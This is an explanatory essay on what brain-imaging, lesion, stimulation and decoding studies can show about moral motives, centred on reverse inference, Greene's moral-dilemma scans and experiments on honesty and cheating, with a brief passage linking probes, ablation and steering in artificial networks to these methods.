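# What neuroscience has established about moral motives, and what carries over to artificial neural networks

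## What a motive is and what kinds of evidence can bear on it

A motive is the state or goal that explains why an agent performs an act. Someone who gives $50 to a famine charity may do so out of concern for hungry people, out of gratitude to a charity that once helped her family, in the hope of praise, or to avoid feeling guilty for keeping the money. The act and its result are the same whichever motive she has.

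The difference matters practically as well as morally. A donor who wants praise will probably give less when nobody is watching, so her motive helps predict what she will do. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what moves people to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Thomas Hobbes held that every voluntary act, including giving, aims at the agent's own good, while Joseph Butler, David Hume and Adam Smith thought that people are sometimes genuinely altruistic. Neuroscientists joined the debate much later, using brain scanners and studies of patients whose injuries had changed their behavior. Researchers now use similar tools to examine artificial neural networks.

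### Motive and its neighbors

An intention is what an agent means to do, and a motive is why she means to do it. *The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024) discusses an English murder case that shows the difference. A man fell out of an ambulance, suffered severe head injuries and went into a coma. His mother injected him with a lethal dose of heroin. She intended to kill him, and her motive was to end what she took to be his suffering. The court convicted her of murder and treated her motive as irrelevant to the verdict.

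The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), thought motive a wider notion than intention. Some motives concern the past. A man who kills in revenge, for example, explains his act by something that has already happened, the killing of his brother. Others, such as friendship, place an act in a certain light without naming any future result. She also denied that motives are causes. Güver disagrees. He holds that motives are desires, which are psychological dispositions that help cause behavior and also make sense of it by showing its aim. Brain research is closer to Güver's view, because an experimenter who looks for a motive in the brain assumes that some state of the agent helps produce the act.

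A justifying reason counts in favor of an act whether or not anyone acts on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister may do so because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A person can also accept two reasons and act on only one. Someone who vacuums early in the morning may believe both that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor, but act on only one of these thoughts. Donald Davidson relied on this possibility in 1963 when he argued that the reasons people act on are causes. So a donor's honest list of good reasons for giving doesn't show which of them moved her.

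Many motives, such as compassion, greed and fear, share their names with emotions. Güver argues that whenever an emotion serves as a motive, we can state the desire it involves, such as the desire to relieve someone's suffering. But emotions also have effects that involve no motive. Someone who shrieks at a face in the window does so because she is startled, not to achieve anything, and much the same is true of someone who sobs with grief. So if a brain scan showed strong feeling in a person who then helped someone, we still wouldn't know whether the feeling gave her a goal or only accompanied the help.

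Character traits such as generosity and callousness are dispositions that last for months or years, whereas a motive belongs to a particular occasion. A generous woman may give one day because her employer is in the room. Personality questionnaires measure these traits, so a researcher who wants to know the motive for a single act has to establish it separately.

### Ultimate and instrumental goals

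People want an ultimate goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a way to get something else. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains the difference through a chain of practical reasoning. A woman wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, so she comes to want to go there. Her desire to go there is instrumental because it depends on her desire for an espresso and her belief about the bar, and it would normally disappear if she learned that the bar had closed. Some desires must be ultimate, because otherwise the chain would run in a circle or go on forever.

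The donor's desires form the same kind of chain. She wants to make the payment because she wants the charity to have the money, and she wants that because she wants people to eat. The chain may end there, or she may want people to eat because the thought of their hunger distresses her and she wants the distress to stop. Psychological egoists hold that the last link is always a desire for some benefit to oneself, while their opponents hold that it is sometimes a desire for another person's welfare.

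A person may act from neither self-interest nor concern for others. Butler observed that a vengeful person wants someone else to suffer, which is a desire for neither person's good. The desires to do one's duty and to obey God also fall outside the two categories. An experiment that ruled out self-interest would therefore not establish concern for others, because the person might have acted from duty. Some desires can't be classified at all, such as my wish to be the one who relieves my friend's suffering.

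Güver gives reasons to doubt that a person's motive is simply her ultimate goal. An athlete may want an Olympic medal partly to make her parents proud. The medal is then instrumental, yet it is the natural answer to why she trains. He proposes that a motive is a "focal desire", the outermost desire that is actually guiding the act and whose satisfaction completes it. Such desires can change partway through an act. A woman reaches into her bag to pay for ice cream, cannot find her wallet, and goes on searching with a new goal, although her hand is doing what it did before. In research on giving, "What was her motive?" can therefore have more than one correct answer, depending on how far along the chain of desires the questioner means to go.

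The origin of a desire is separate from its object. A child whose parents praise her for kindness may come to want other people to do well without thinking of praise. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argued in 2019 that a desire learned through reward still counts as altruistic, though of a "non-classical" kind because its source is selfish. If they are right, evidence that reward helped to form a desire does not show that the person now wants the reward.

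### One act and many circumstances

Several motives can lead to the same act, so a single donation is weak evidence of the donor's goal. Each motive would also lead to different acts in different situations, so an observer can learn more from how the donor's behavior changes across situations. The table shows what a donor with only one motive might do as the circumstances change.

| Only motive | The gift is secret | She can easily avoid the appeal | Someone else has already met the need |
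|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the hungry | Gives | Reads it and gives | Keeps the money |
| Gratitude to the charity | Gives | Reads it and gives | May still give |
| Hope of praise | Keeps the money | Avoids it unless others would notice | Gives if others are watching |
| Escape from guilt | Gives | Avoids it | Keeps the money |

Keeping the gift secret distinguishes the praise-seeking donor from the other three. Concern and guilt lead to different choices only when the donor can easily avoid the appeal. The psychologist Daniel Batson built a long series of experiments on this contrast.

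Real donors may have several motives at once, and the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought mixed motives were more common than single ones. A skeptic can also revise a proposed motive to fit the results, for instance by supposing that the donor would still feel guilty later even if she looked away. Researchers can test the revised version, since it makes its own predictions, but this process has no obvious end point. Asking donors directly is of limited help because they may not know what moved them, and a donor who hopes for praise has good reason to report concern for others. Brain measurements are appealing partly because they do not depend on the donor's own account.

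### Brain scans and four regions

Most of the brain evidence on motives comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. When neurons in a region become more active, more oxygenated blood flows there over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the magnetic difference. Poldrack and Wagner (2004) explain in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* that researchers compare scans from tasks that engage a particular mental process with scans from tasks that don't. Every part of the brain is always somewhat active, so when researchers call a region "active", they usually mean that its signal was higher in one task than in another.

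Four regions come up repeatedly in this research:

- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which researchers associate with value, emotion and social choice.
- The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, toward the front, and is often active when people feel pain, see others in pain or face conflicting responses.
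- The anterior insula is the front part of a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain, and its activity often rises with pain, disgust and awareness of the body.
- The ventral striatum lies deep beneath the cortex and often responds when people expect or receive a reward.

All four are also active in many tasks that have nothing to do with morality.

### Four kinds of evidence

Neurologists drew the first maps of human brain function from injuries and from electrical stimulation during surgery. Brain scanning overtook both methods in the late twentieth century. In *Causal mapping of human brain function*, Siddiqi and colleagues (2022) argue that the field gained much detail from this change but became less able to identify causes. A claim about motives can go wrong when it relies on a method suited to a different question.

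Scanning people during a task can show which brain activity accompanies it. If a region is more active when people give money than when they keep it, the region may help produce the decision, or it may do something else that happens at the same time. Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, describes this problem for risky choices, where a region may be active because it is critical to the decision or because it controls bodily changes such as a pounding heart. Good control tasks reduce this doubt but never remove it. Siddiqi and colleagues point out that the researcher changes the task and measures the brain, which is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether the brain activity causes the behavior. Inferring a particular motive from an active region is also a reverse inference, which is risky when the region serves many processes.

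Lesion studies compare people who have damage to a given brain region with people who have other damage or none, which can help show whether a person needs that region to do something. For example, scans had linked the front part of the left inferior prefrontal cortex to judgments about the meanings of words, but scans alone could not settle whether the region was necessary for them. Most patients with damage there could still make these judgments accurately, but they were much slower. Joseph Devlin and colleagues found a similar slowing in 2003 when they briefly disrupted the area with magnetic pulses. Poldrack and Wagner concluded that the region may not be strictly necessary for working out meaning, though it is necessary for normal access to it.

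Lesion evidence also has gaps. If damage to a region impairs an ability, damage elsewhere might impair it too, as *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cautions. A patient may also perform normally after damage because a different brain system can produce the same behavior. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* concludes from this that some behaviors may have no single area that is both necessary and sufficient. If a patient recovers as surviving circuits adapt, it is unclear whether the lost tissue was ever necessary. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises this difficulty and notes that lasting impairments tend to follow very large lesions. Motives are especially hard to infer from lesions, because a patient who stops giving to charity after an injury may have lost concern for others, or may have lost the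 ability to plan ahead and manage money.

Stimulating a brain region can show what activity there can produce. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), researchers apply magnetic pulses through the scalp. In some epilepsy patients, they can instead pass current through electrodes that surgeons have implanted to locate the source of seizures. Siddiqi and colleagues cite a case in which this kind of electrical stimulation, applied to a site in the anterior cingulate cortex, induced a "will to persevere". This comes closer to a motive than most brain findings do, because the current changed how driven the patient felt. It did not supply a moral goal, though, since people can persevere in a theft as well as in a rescue. The effect may also not be confined to the stimulated site, because stimulation can influence connected regions, and researchers do not always know whether they are exciting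 or inhibiting the tissue.

The same review roughly rates how well each method can support causal claims, on a scale with a maximum of 6½ points. Imaging during a task scores 2, naturally occurring lesions 4½ and targeted stimulation 5½. Only a combination of causal methods with consistent results reaches the maximum. The scores reflect which criteria a method can meet in principle, so the score for lesions does not make a poor lesion study stronger evidence.

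Decoding tests what information brain activity contains. Researchers record patterns of brain activity under two or more known conditions, train a classifier to tell the patterns apart, and test it on recordings that were not used in training. With two equally common conditions, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A reliably higher score means that the patterns differ in some way that tracks the conditions, but it does not show what the difference is. If people give in front of an audience in one condition and alone in the other, a classifier may succeed by detecting responses to the sight of faces, even if the recordings contain no trace of a wish for praise. The brain may also not use the information that the classifier relies on.

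### The corresponding tools for artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units, usually in layers, that pass numbers to one another. The numbers the units produce for a given input are called activations, and together they make up the network's internal activity. A probe, which corresponds to decoding in neuroscience, is a simple classifier or direction that researchers use to read information from this activity. In ablation, which corresponds to a lesion, they remove or silence part of the network and see what changes. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applies the logic of lesion studies in this way. In steering, which corresponds to brain stimulation, researchers add a chosen direction to the activity and see how the network's behavior changes.

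## Inferring a mental process from an active brain region

When a brain region becomes active during a task, researchers often conclude that the person is undergoing a mental process that earlier studies linked to that region. One much-debated example is *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, in which Greene and colleagues (2001) scanned people as they judged whether it was acceptable to harm someone for the sake of others. They concluded from the active regions and response times that emotion influenced some of the judgments.

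### Scans of people judging moral dilemmas

The experiment grew out of a puzzle in philosophy. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone hits a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of hitting the switch. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people disapprove. The fact that pushing the stranger uses him as a means does not seem to explain the difference, because most people still approve of diverting the trolley when the side track loops back toward the five and only the body of the person on the loop would stop it.

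Greene and colleagues proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this response explains why people judge the two cases differently. They tested the idea with 60 dilemmas. Some were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. A moral dilemma counted as "personal" if the proposed act would seriously injure a particular person or group and did more than deflect an existing threat onto someone else, such as throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The other moral dilemmas, including the trolley case and keeping the money from a lost wallet, were "impersonal".

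Nine undergraduates took part in each of two experiments. They read the dilemmas in the scanner and pressed a button to call each proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate", while the researchers measured brain activity around the moment of the answer. The first experiment gave these results:

| Region | Activity during personal dilemmas, compared with the others | Process that earlier studies had linked to the region |
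|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal gyrus | Higher | Emotion |
| Posterior cingulate gyrus | Higher | Emotion |
| Angular gyrus, both sides | Higher | Emotion |
| Right middle frontal gyrus | Lower | Working memory |
| Parietal lobe, both sides | Lower | Working memory |

The second experiment gave nearly the same results, except that the difference in the middle frontal gyrus did not recur.

Earlier studies had associated the first three regions with emotion, so the researchers took the extra activity there as a sign that personal dilemmas engaged people's emotions more. That activity could not show that emotion affected anyone's answer, because a feeling may accompany a judgment without influencing it.

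Greene and colleagues looked at response times for signs that emotion influenced the judgments. If people have an automatic negative response to pushing the stranger, those who approve must answer despite it, which should slow them down. Similarly, people are slower to name the color of green ink when the printed word is "red". In the second experiment, people took longer to approve of personal acts than to disapprove of them, while the other dilemmas showed no significant difference. The researchers said this strongly suggested that emotion was influencing the judgments and not just accompanying them.

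### The response times reconsidered

Eight years later, *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) found that a few of the dilemmas had produced the effect. These described personal harms with no compelling justification, and participants reliably rejected them quickly. The quick rejections lowered the average time for disapproval, which made approval look slow by comparison. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out dilemmas in which fewer than 5 percent of participants approved of the act.

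Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, agreed that the original effect was an artifact but continued to defend the dual-process theory that had grown out of the experiment. The theory holds that automatic emotional responses drive people's typical disapproval of killing one person to save several, and that controlled reasoning drives approval.

In his defense, Greene relied mainly on newer evidence. In a 2008 experiment, he and his colleagues gave people difficult personal dilemmas, sometimes under a cognitive load (an extra demand on their attention). The load slowed approvals but not disapprovals, as one would expect if approval depends more on controlled reasoning. The experiment is weaker evidence about emotion, because someone could also disapprove quickly by applying a simple rule against killing. For the role of emotion, Greene cited studies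 of patients with brain damage and an experiment in which people in a good mood approved of the harmful act more often.

Greene also had to explain why approval did not generally take longer. In the 2008 experiment, he and his colleagues found that people who seldom approved took longer to approve than to disapprove, while those who often approved were quicker to approve. He suggested that some additional process speeds up frequent approvers, and left the matter to future research.

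Without the response-time effect, the 2001 experiment's only evidence that emotion played a role was which brain regions were active. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably activity in those regions indicates emotion.

### The fallacy and Bayes' rule

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack had already examined this kind of reasoning. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called it "reverse inference", because it runs from brain activity back to a mental process. Applied to the dilemmas, it has this form:

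1. In this experiment, the medial frontal gyrus was active when people considered personal dilemmas.
2. In other studies, the medial frontal gyrus was active when people experienced emotion.
3. Therefore, people in this experiment experienced emotion.

This inference is deductively invalid because it affirms the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a water main may have burst. The conclusion would follow only if the region were active when people experienced emotion and at no other time.

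Researchers have inferred motives in the same way. Poldrack describes a brain-imaging experiment where people could punish partners who had failed to cooperate with them in an economic exchange. The dorsal striatum was active when they punished effectively, and the researchers took this to show that people find such punishment rewarding. The strength of this inference depends on how often the dorsal striatum is active for other reasons.

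Scientists rarely need deductive certainty, and Poldrack thought that reverse inference could still be useful for discovering how the brain works. He used Bayes' rule to calculate how much a finding of brain activity should raise our confidence that a process is taking place:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) ÷ [P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)]

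The vertical bar means "given". P(process) is the prior, the probability we assign to the process before seeing the scan. P(process | activity) is the posterior, the probability we should assign afterward.

Poldrack's example was Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that is well known for its role in language. He wanted to know how strongly activity there indicates that a person is processing language. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers, for activity within a cube 20 millimeters wide in this area. These were the counts:

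| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons, a proportion of 0.191. It was active in 199 of the 2,353 others, a proportion of 0.085. If we think beforehand that a new task is as likely as not to involve language, the prior is 0.5, and the calculation is:

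(0.191 × 0.5) ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

Activity in one of the best-known language regions of the brain therefore raises the probability of language processing from 50 percent to 69 percent.

A Bayes factor measures the strength of this evidence. Here it is the first proportion divided by the second, or about 2.26. Seeing the activity multiplies the odds of language processing by this number. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

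### How the prior and selectivity change the answer

The Bayes factor depends on selectivity, the degree to which a region responds to one process and not to others. If a region were equally likely to be active with or without language, the Bayes factor would be 1 and we could learn nothing about language from its activity. Poldrack found that the Bayes factor also depends on the region's size. When he repeated the search with different-sized cubes around the same point, it was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimeters wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimeters wide. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimeter cube.

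The table below applies Bayes' rule to three of Poldrack's cubes and to a hypothetical region that just reaches the threshold for strong evidence. Each entry is the probability of language processing given the scan result.

| Region | Bayes factor | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm cube | 1.7 | 16% | 63% | 87% |
| 20 mm cube | 2.26 | 20% | 69% | 90% |
| 4 mm cube | 4.5 | 33% | 82% | 95% |
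| Hypothetical region | 10 | 53% | 91% | 98% |

Researchers tend to use reverse inference when a task did not directly manipulate the mental process in question, and in such cases the prior probability that the process was engaged should be fairly low. If that prior is 10 percent, even strong evidence raises the probability to only slightly above one half.

Of the 365 comparisons with activity, 166 (45 percent) involved language. Using 45 percent as the probability that activity in a new experiment involves language assumes a prior of 27 percent, the share of language comparisons in the database. That prior reflects what researchers have chosen to study and may have little to do with the new experiment.

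The categories in the database were also coarse, with labels such as "attention", "memory" and "reasoning". Estimating how selective a region is for guilt or compassion would require many studies that isolated those states and labeled them consistently.

Poldrack recommended strengthening a reverse inference with independent evidence that raises the prior, and gave the response times in the 2001 dilemma experiment as an example. This was reasonable at the time, but the reanalysis three years after his recommendation removed that support.

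### How selective are the "emotion" regions?

The regions that Greene and colleagues linked to emotion are active in many other tasks, and the philosopher Colin Klein calls such regions "pluripotent". His paper *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* points out that moral decisions consistently activate a network that includes the posterior cingulate cortex and the vmPFC, and that people also use this network when they imagine themselves in someone else's situation. Klein therefore suggests that different dilemmas make different demands on a single network, rather than engaging separate pathways for emotion and reasoning. On this view, a personal dilemma might produce more activity because it requires more imagination.

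Quinlan and Cohen add in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) that neuroscientists now discuss these regions as part of the default mode network, which is often more active when people rest than when they work on a task. They cite a 2018 experiment on working memory in which activity in this network reflected how detailed people's thoughts were, not their emotional tone. They also cite a 2004 report by Greene's team that activity in part of the posterior cingulate predicted approval of harmful acts. If activity there indicated the emotion that makes people disapprove, one would expect it to predict disapproval. Greene's team replied that emotion and reasoning do not correspond so simply to the two kinds of judgment. Quinlan and Cohen regard this as an after-the-fact adjustment that makes the theory hard to refute.

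In a small follow-up in the 2001 paper, Greene and colleagues asked five people to name the colors of emotional and neutral words. The emotional words activated many parts of the brain but produced no significant activity in the regions that the main experiment had linked to emotion. The researchers concluded that merely reading emotional words could not explain their result for the medial frontal gyrus. The follow-up also gives some reason to doubt that activity in these regions is a general sign of emotion, although five people are too few to settle this.

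It is still plausible that the personal dilemmas upset people more, but most readers would expect this without a scan, so the scan adds little evidence for it. Nor does the scan directly support the harder claim that emotion drove the judgments. As Quinlan and Cohen observe, the 2001 imaging compared types of dilemma and did not show that people who approved had different brain activity from people who disapproved.

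### Comparing hypotheses and narrowing the task

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think critics have been too hard on reverse inference. In 2014 the philosopher Edouard Machery defended it as a comparison of likelihoods, in which evidence favors whichever of two hypotheses makes it more probable. Activity in Poldrack's 20-millimeter cube favors language over its absence, whatever the prior, because the probability of that activity is 0.191 with language and 0.085 without it.

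The conclusion is only comparative, so it doesn't establish how probable either hypothesis is. That may be enough for a researcher choosing between two theories, but the result depends on which theories she compares. For example, activity in the medial frontal gyrus might favor emotion over mental arithmetic, but it would not favor emotion over imagining oneself in another person's place if the two were equally likely to produce that activity.

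Florian Hutzler proposed restricting reverse inference to one kind of task. A region that does many things may do only one of them when people read, so a researcher studying reading can estimate the region's selectivity from reading experiments alone. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), Poldrack accepted this analysis and noted that he and Anthony Wagner had made a similar point about the left prefrontal cortex in 2004. He said he had never considered reverse inference wholly fallacious and regretted that reviewers had begun to write of "the reverse inference fallacy". But he objected that researchers almost always use it in tasks where they don't know what to expect, and seldom have earlier data from very similar tasks.

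Klein gives a deductively valid version of the restricted inference. If a region performs a certain function in one context, and a new experiment falls within that context, then activity in the region shows that the function is taking place. Deciding what counts as the same context is difficult. The fusiform face area, for example, is more active when people look at faces than when they look at houses. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues treated recognizing faces as a distinct task and took this result as evidence of a specialized system for faces. Alumit Ishai and colleagues treated recognizing faces and recognizing houses as two cases of a single process, and interpreted the same result as a difference within that process. Personal and impersonal dilemmas raise the same problem, because researchers who disagree about whether judging them is one task or two will interpret the same scans differently.

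### Large databases and decoding

In *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, Poldrack and Yarkoni (2015) attribute the problem to a practical limit on experiments, each of which can compare too few conditions to show that a region responds to one process and not to dozens of others. They propose combining hundreds or thousands of studies, and using classifiers to infer mental states from patterns across the brain, which may be much more selective than any region within them. In 2009 Poldrack and two colleagues trained a classifier on brain scans of some people and used it to identify the mental states of others. It was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

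Decoding can also test whether a psychological category is useful. Klein describes how Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues did this in a meta-analysis of experiments on mental control. Their classifier could distinguish most of the supposed components, including response inhibition and working memory, but was much worse at distinguishing task switching, which may mean that task switching is not a distinct process. The patterns of brain activity also overlapped, so the researchers could not assign each component to its own region.

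In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger concluded that part of the anterior cingulate cortex was selective for pain, relying on Neurosynth, an automated database that Tal Yarkoni had helped create. Yarkoni disputed their conclusion in *Still not selective*. The scores on Neurosynth's maps indicate whether activity at a location is associated with studies of pain, and this association can be strong even if the location responds to many other things. Even with a large database, estimating the probability of pain given the activity still requires a prior. Yarkoni mapped this probability separately with a prior taken from the data and with a prior of 50 percent.

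### What a successful decoder leaves open

In *What Decoding Can't Do*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues that even an accurate decoder may not reveal how the brain carries out a process. He distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. A predictive reverse inference treats brain activity as a reliable sign of a mental process, much as a rash can indicate measles without causing it. A functional reverse inference makes the stronger claim that the activity is the mechanism by which the brain carries out the process. Weiskopf thinks that in many decoding studies, researchers offer evidence for the predictive claim and then draw the functional conclusion.

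He gives three reasons for caution:

- Classifiers can exploit activity that is not part of the process. In one experiment, researchers could decode responses to reinforcement from 30 percent of all voxels, the small units of volume that make up a brain scan. These voxels were spread across almost every major division of the brain, and it is hard to believe that all of them have the job of processing reinforcement.
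- Researchers choose settings that affect both a classifier's accuracy and the weight it gives to each location. The most accurate settings can produce maps that vary more and make less biological sense, so the weights are a poor guide to which regions do the work.
- Classifiers are not designed to find causes. They can work equally well whether the activity they detect causes the process or results from it.

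In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf concludes that pattern analysis alone provides no new answer to the old worries about reverse inference.

How serious this is depends on the question. A doctor who needs to know whether an unresponsive patient is in pain could use a reliable sign of pain, whatever its causal role. A researcher studying motives needs more evidence, because detecting a donor's compassion with a decoder would not establish that it moved her to give. One way to get that evidence would be to change her compassion and observe whether she still gave.

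According to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017), the classifiers that most accurately predict mental states from brain activity usually distinguish only a few specific states or tasks, and there was little evidence that they worked in new laboratories, experimental designs and populations. Databases such as Neurosynth cover many more processes but with less precision.

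Recent work suggests that the problem has only partly eased. Researchers can now estimate selectivity from large datasets, which few could do in 2001. But *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025), an article on the legal and ethical uses of such data, warns that decoding remains risky when several mental states can produce the same pattern. A pattern found in anxious people, for example, identifies anxiety in someone else only if other states do not produce it. Quinlan and Cohen criticize the evidence for the dual-process theory on the same grounds, more than twenty years after the first scans.

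Decoding is most promising for states that experimenters can produce at will and check independently, such as pain from a hot probe on the skin. Training examples are harder to obtain for motives. To train a classifier to tell whether someone gave out of concern or guilt, researchers would first need examples of giving whose motives they already knew.

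## Honest choices with and without signs of self-control

Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, gave people repeated chances to win money by lying, and tested whether those who stayed honest had to resist temptation or did not feel it. They drew their main conclusion about honesty from an absence of brain activity, whereas most brain-imaging researchers infer a mental process from the presence of activity.

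They called the two possibilities "will" and "grace". The will hypothesis is that honesty takes self-control, as refusing cake does for a hungry dieter. The grace hypothesis is that honest people do not need self-control because they are not tempted.

Aristotle drew a similar distinction between the self-controlled person, who has bad desires and acts against them, and the virtuous person, who does not have them. But he thought the virtuous person must also choose the honest act for its own sake and from a settled character. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. He may feel no urge to cheat, yet he does not act from concern for honesty. An experiment could therefore support the grace hypothesis without showing that anyone had a moral motive.

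### The coin-prediction task

Participants lay in a scanner and tried to predict computerized coin flips. They won money when they were right and lost the same amount when they were wrong. In some trials they recorded their prediction before the flip, so they could not cheat. In others they kept the prediction to themselves, pressed a button at random, and reported after the flip whether they had been right. Greene and Paxton told participants that the experiment was about paranormal ability and that people might foresee the future better when their predictions were private and money was at stake.

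Each person was due to complete 70 trials of each kind, worth $3 to $7 apiece. Another 70 trials with private predictions were worth at most 50 cents each, so cheaters could look honest on them without giving up much money.

The researchers could not identify individual lies, because an honest guesser is right about half the time, but they could identify people who reported improbably high accuracy. Of the 35 participants, 14 reported being right at least 69 percent of the time, which an honest guesser would achieve by chance less than once in a thousand cases. This "dishonest" group averaged 84 percent. The 14 people with the lowest scores, the "honest" group, averaged 52 percent, and the other seven were labeled "ambiguous". These labels describe how people behaved in the experiment, not their general character.

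Greene and Paxton compared trials in which honest participants admitted a loss they could have hidden with trials in which nobody could have hidden the loss. If honesty takes will, admitting the first kind of loss should take longer and should increase activity in regions associated with cognitive control, the ability to override an impulse or habit. These regions include the ACC and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes. In its strongest form, the grace hypothesis predicts no difference.

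The average response times, in milliseconds, were:

| Group | Loss they could have hidden | Loss they could not have hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 556 | 580 |
| Ambiguous | 585 | 548 |
| Dishonest | 800 | 611 |

Honest participants were no slower when they could have lied, but dishonest participants took almost a fifth of a second longer. In the brain scans, activity rose in the ACC, the DLPFC and several other regions when dishonest participants admitted a loss they could have hidden. Honest participants showed no significant increase anywhere in the brain. The researchers then searched only the regions that had responded in the dishonest group, using a much more lenient statistical threshold, and still found no significant increase.

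When Greene and Paxton described the task to 50 people in Harvard Square, 68 percent expected instead that those who chose not to cheat would be tempted and would resist.

### From no extra activity to no temptation

Greene and Paxton pointed out that their conclusion about the honest group was not a reverse inference, since there was no activity to interpret. But the conclusion does assume that resisting temptation would have produced activity they could detect.

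The strength of a null result as evidence depends heavily on how often the scans would detect the effort of resisting temptation. Suppose they would detect it 80 percent of the time and give a false positive 5 percent of the time. A null result then has a probability of 0.95 if people are not resisting and 0.20 if they are, so the Bayes factor is 4.75 in favor of no resistance. If the scans would detect the effort only 30 percent of the time, the Bayes factor falls to about 1.4, and a null result is very weak evidence.

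With only 14 honest participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It would probably have detected a large one, because the same comparison gave clear results in 14 dishonest people. The honest participants also admitted about three times as many avoidable losses each, which should have made their average responses easier to measure. A direct comparison confirmed that the groups differed in the ACC and the right DLPFC. The data are therefore good evidence that honest participants used less extra control than dishonest ones, but weaker evidence that they used none.

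The groups also differed in their experience with the task. To get enough cheaters, the researchers had invited back people who seemed to have cheated in pilot tests. Eleven of the 14 honest participants were new to the task, compared with five of the 14 dishonest ones. Greene and Paxton replied that a statistical model based mostly on brain activity predicted how often people cheated among both newcomers and returners. But they had fitted the model to the same 35 people and had not tested it on anyone else.

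It is also unclear what the control regions were doing in the dishonest group. They may have been helping people resist temptation, often without success, or override a habit of telling the truth. Greene and Paxton thought the simplest explanation might be that these regions were active whenever someone was deciding whether to lie. If so, the lack of extra activity in honest participants suggests only that they were not reconsidering whether to lie in every trial. Someone who badly wanted the money but decided at the start to report honestly might have produced the same scans. The researchers acknowledged that honest participants could have felt temptation early on and put an end to it.

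The dishonest group's occasional honesty looks like a case of will. Greene and Paxton called it "limited honesty" and said that the grace hypothesis applied only to people who were consistently honest. *Will vs. Grace*, a science journalist's review of the experiment in National Geographic, found this distinction unpersuasive. The restriction means the grace hypothesis no longer describes honesty in general, but the will and grace hypotheses could both be true of different people.

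### A person's usual behavior

In *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) developed this idea with a task that let them identify each apparent lie. They showed 40 people pairs of cartoon images and said that every pair contained three differences. Participants earned 5, 20 or 40 cents by reporting that they had found all three, and usually did not have to point them out. Half of the 144 pairs had only one or two differences, so anyone who claimed to have found three was either lying or mistaken.

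On average, participants made false claims about 26 percent of these pairs. Some did so only once or twice, and a few almost every time. None guessed that the experiment was about honesty.

When they chose to be honest, people who cheated more had higher activity in the ACC and the left inferior frontal gyrus (IFG), a region associated with stopping a habitual response. This result came from a whole-brain analysis without correction for multiple comparisons. In individual decisions, more activity in the left IFG went with a lower probability of cheating among frequent cheaters and a higher probability among mostly honest people. Speer and colleagues concluded that control helps people override their "moral default", allowing honest people to cheat and cheaters to be honest.

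The coefficients of their model show where the relationship reverses. If the variables are measured in standard deviations, as the size of the coefficients suggests, then the effect of IFG activity on the log-odds of cheating is:

0.42 − 0.38 × (standard deviations above the average amount of cheating)

This becomes negative at about 1.1 standard deviations, which corresponds to cheating on roughly 55 percent of the available pairs. So the evidence that control makes cheaters honest comes from a minority of participants.

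A different weakness in the evidence about honest people is that their few false claims may have been mistakes. Extra activity in the IFG could then reflect uncertainty about the answer. Participants made false claims about 36 percent of pairs with two differences and 16 percent of pairs with one. The researchers took this as a preference for smaller lies, but mistakes could produce the same pattern, because people are more likely to imagine one extra difference than two. A pilot test with 205 people helped the researchers choose images and timings that made such mistakes unlikely, but someone with only two false claims may still have made two mistakes.

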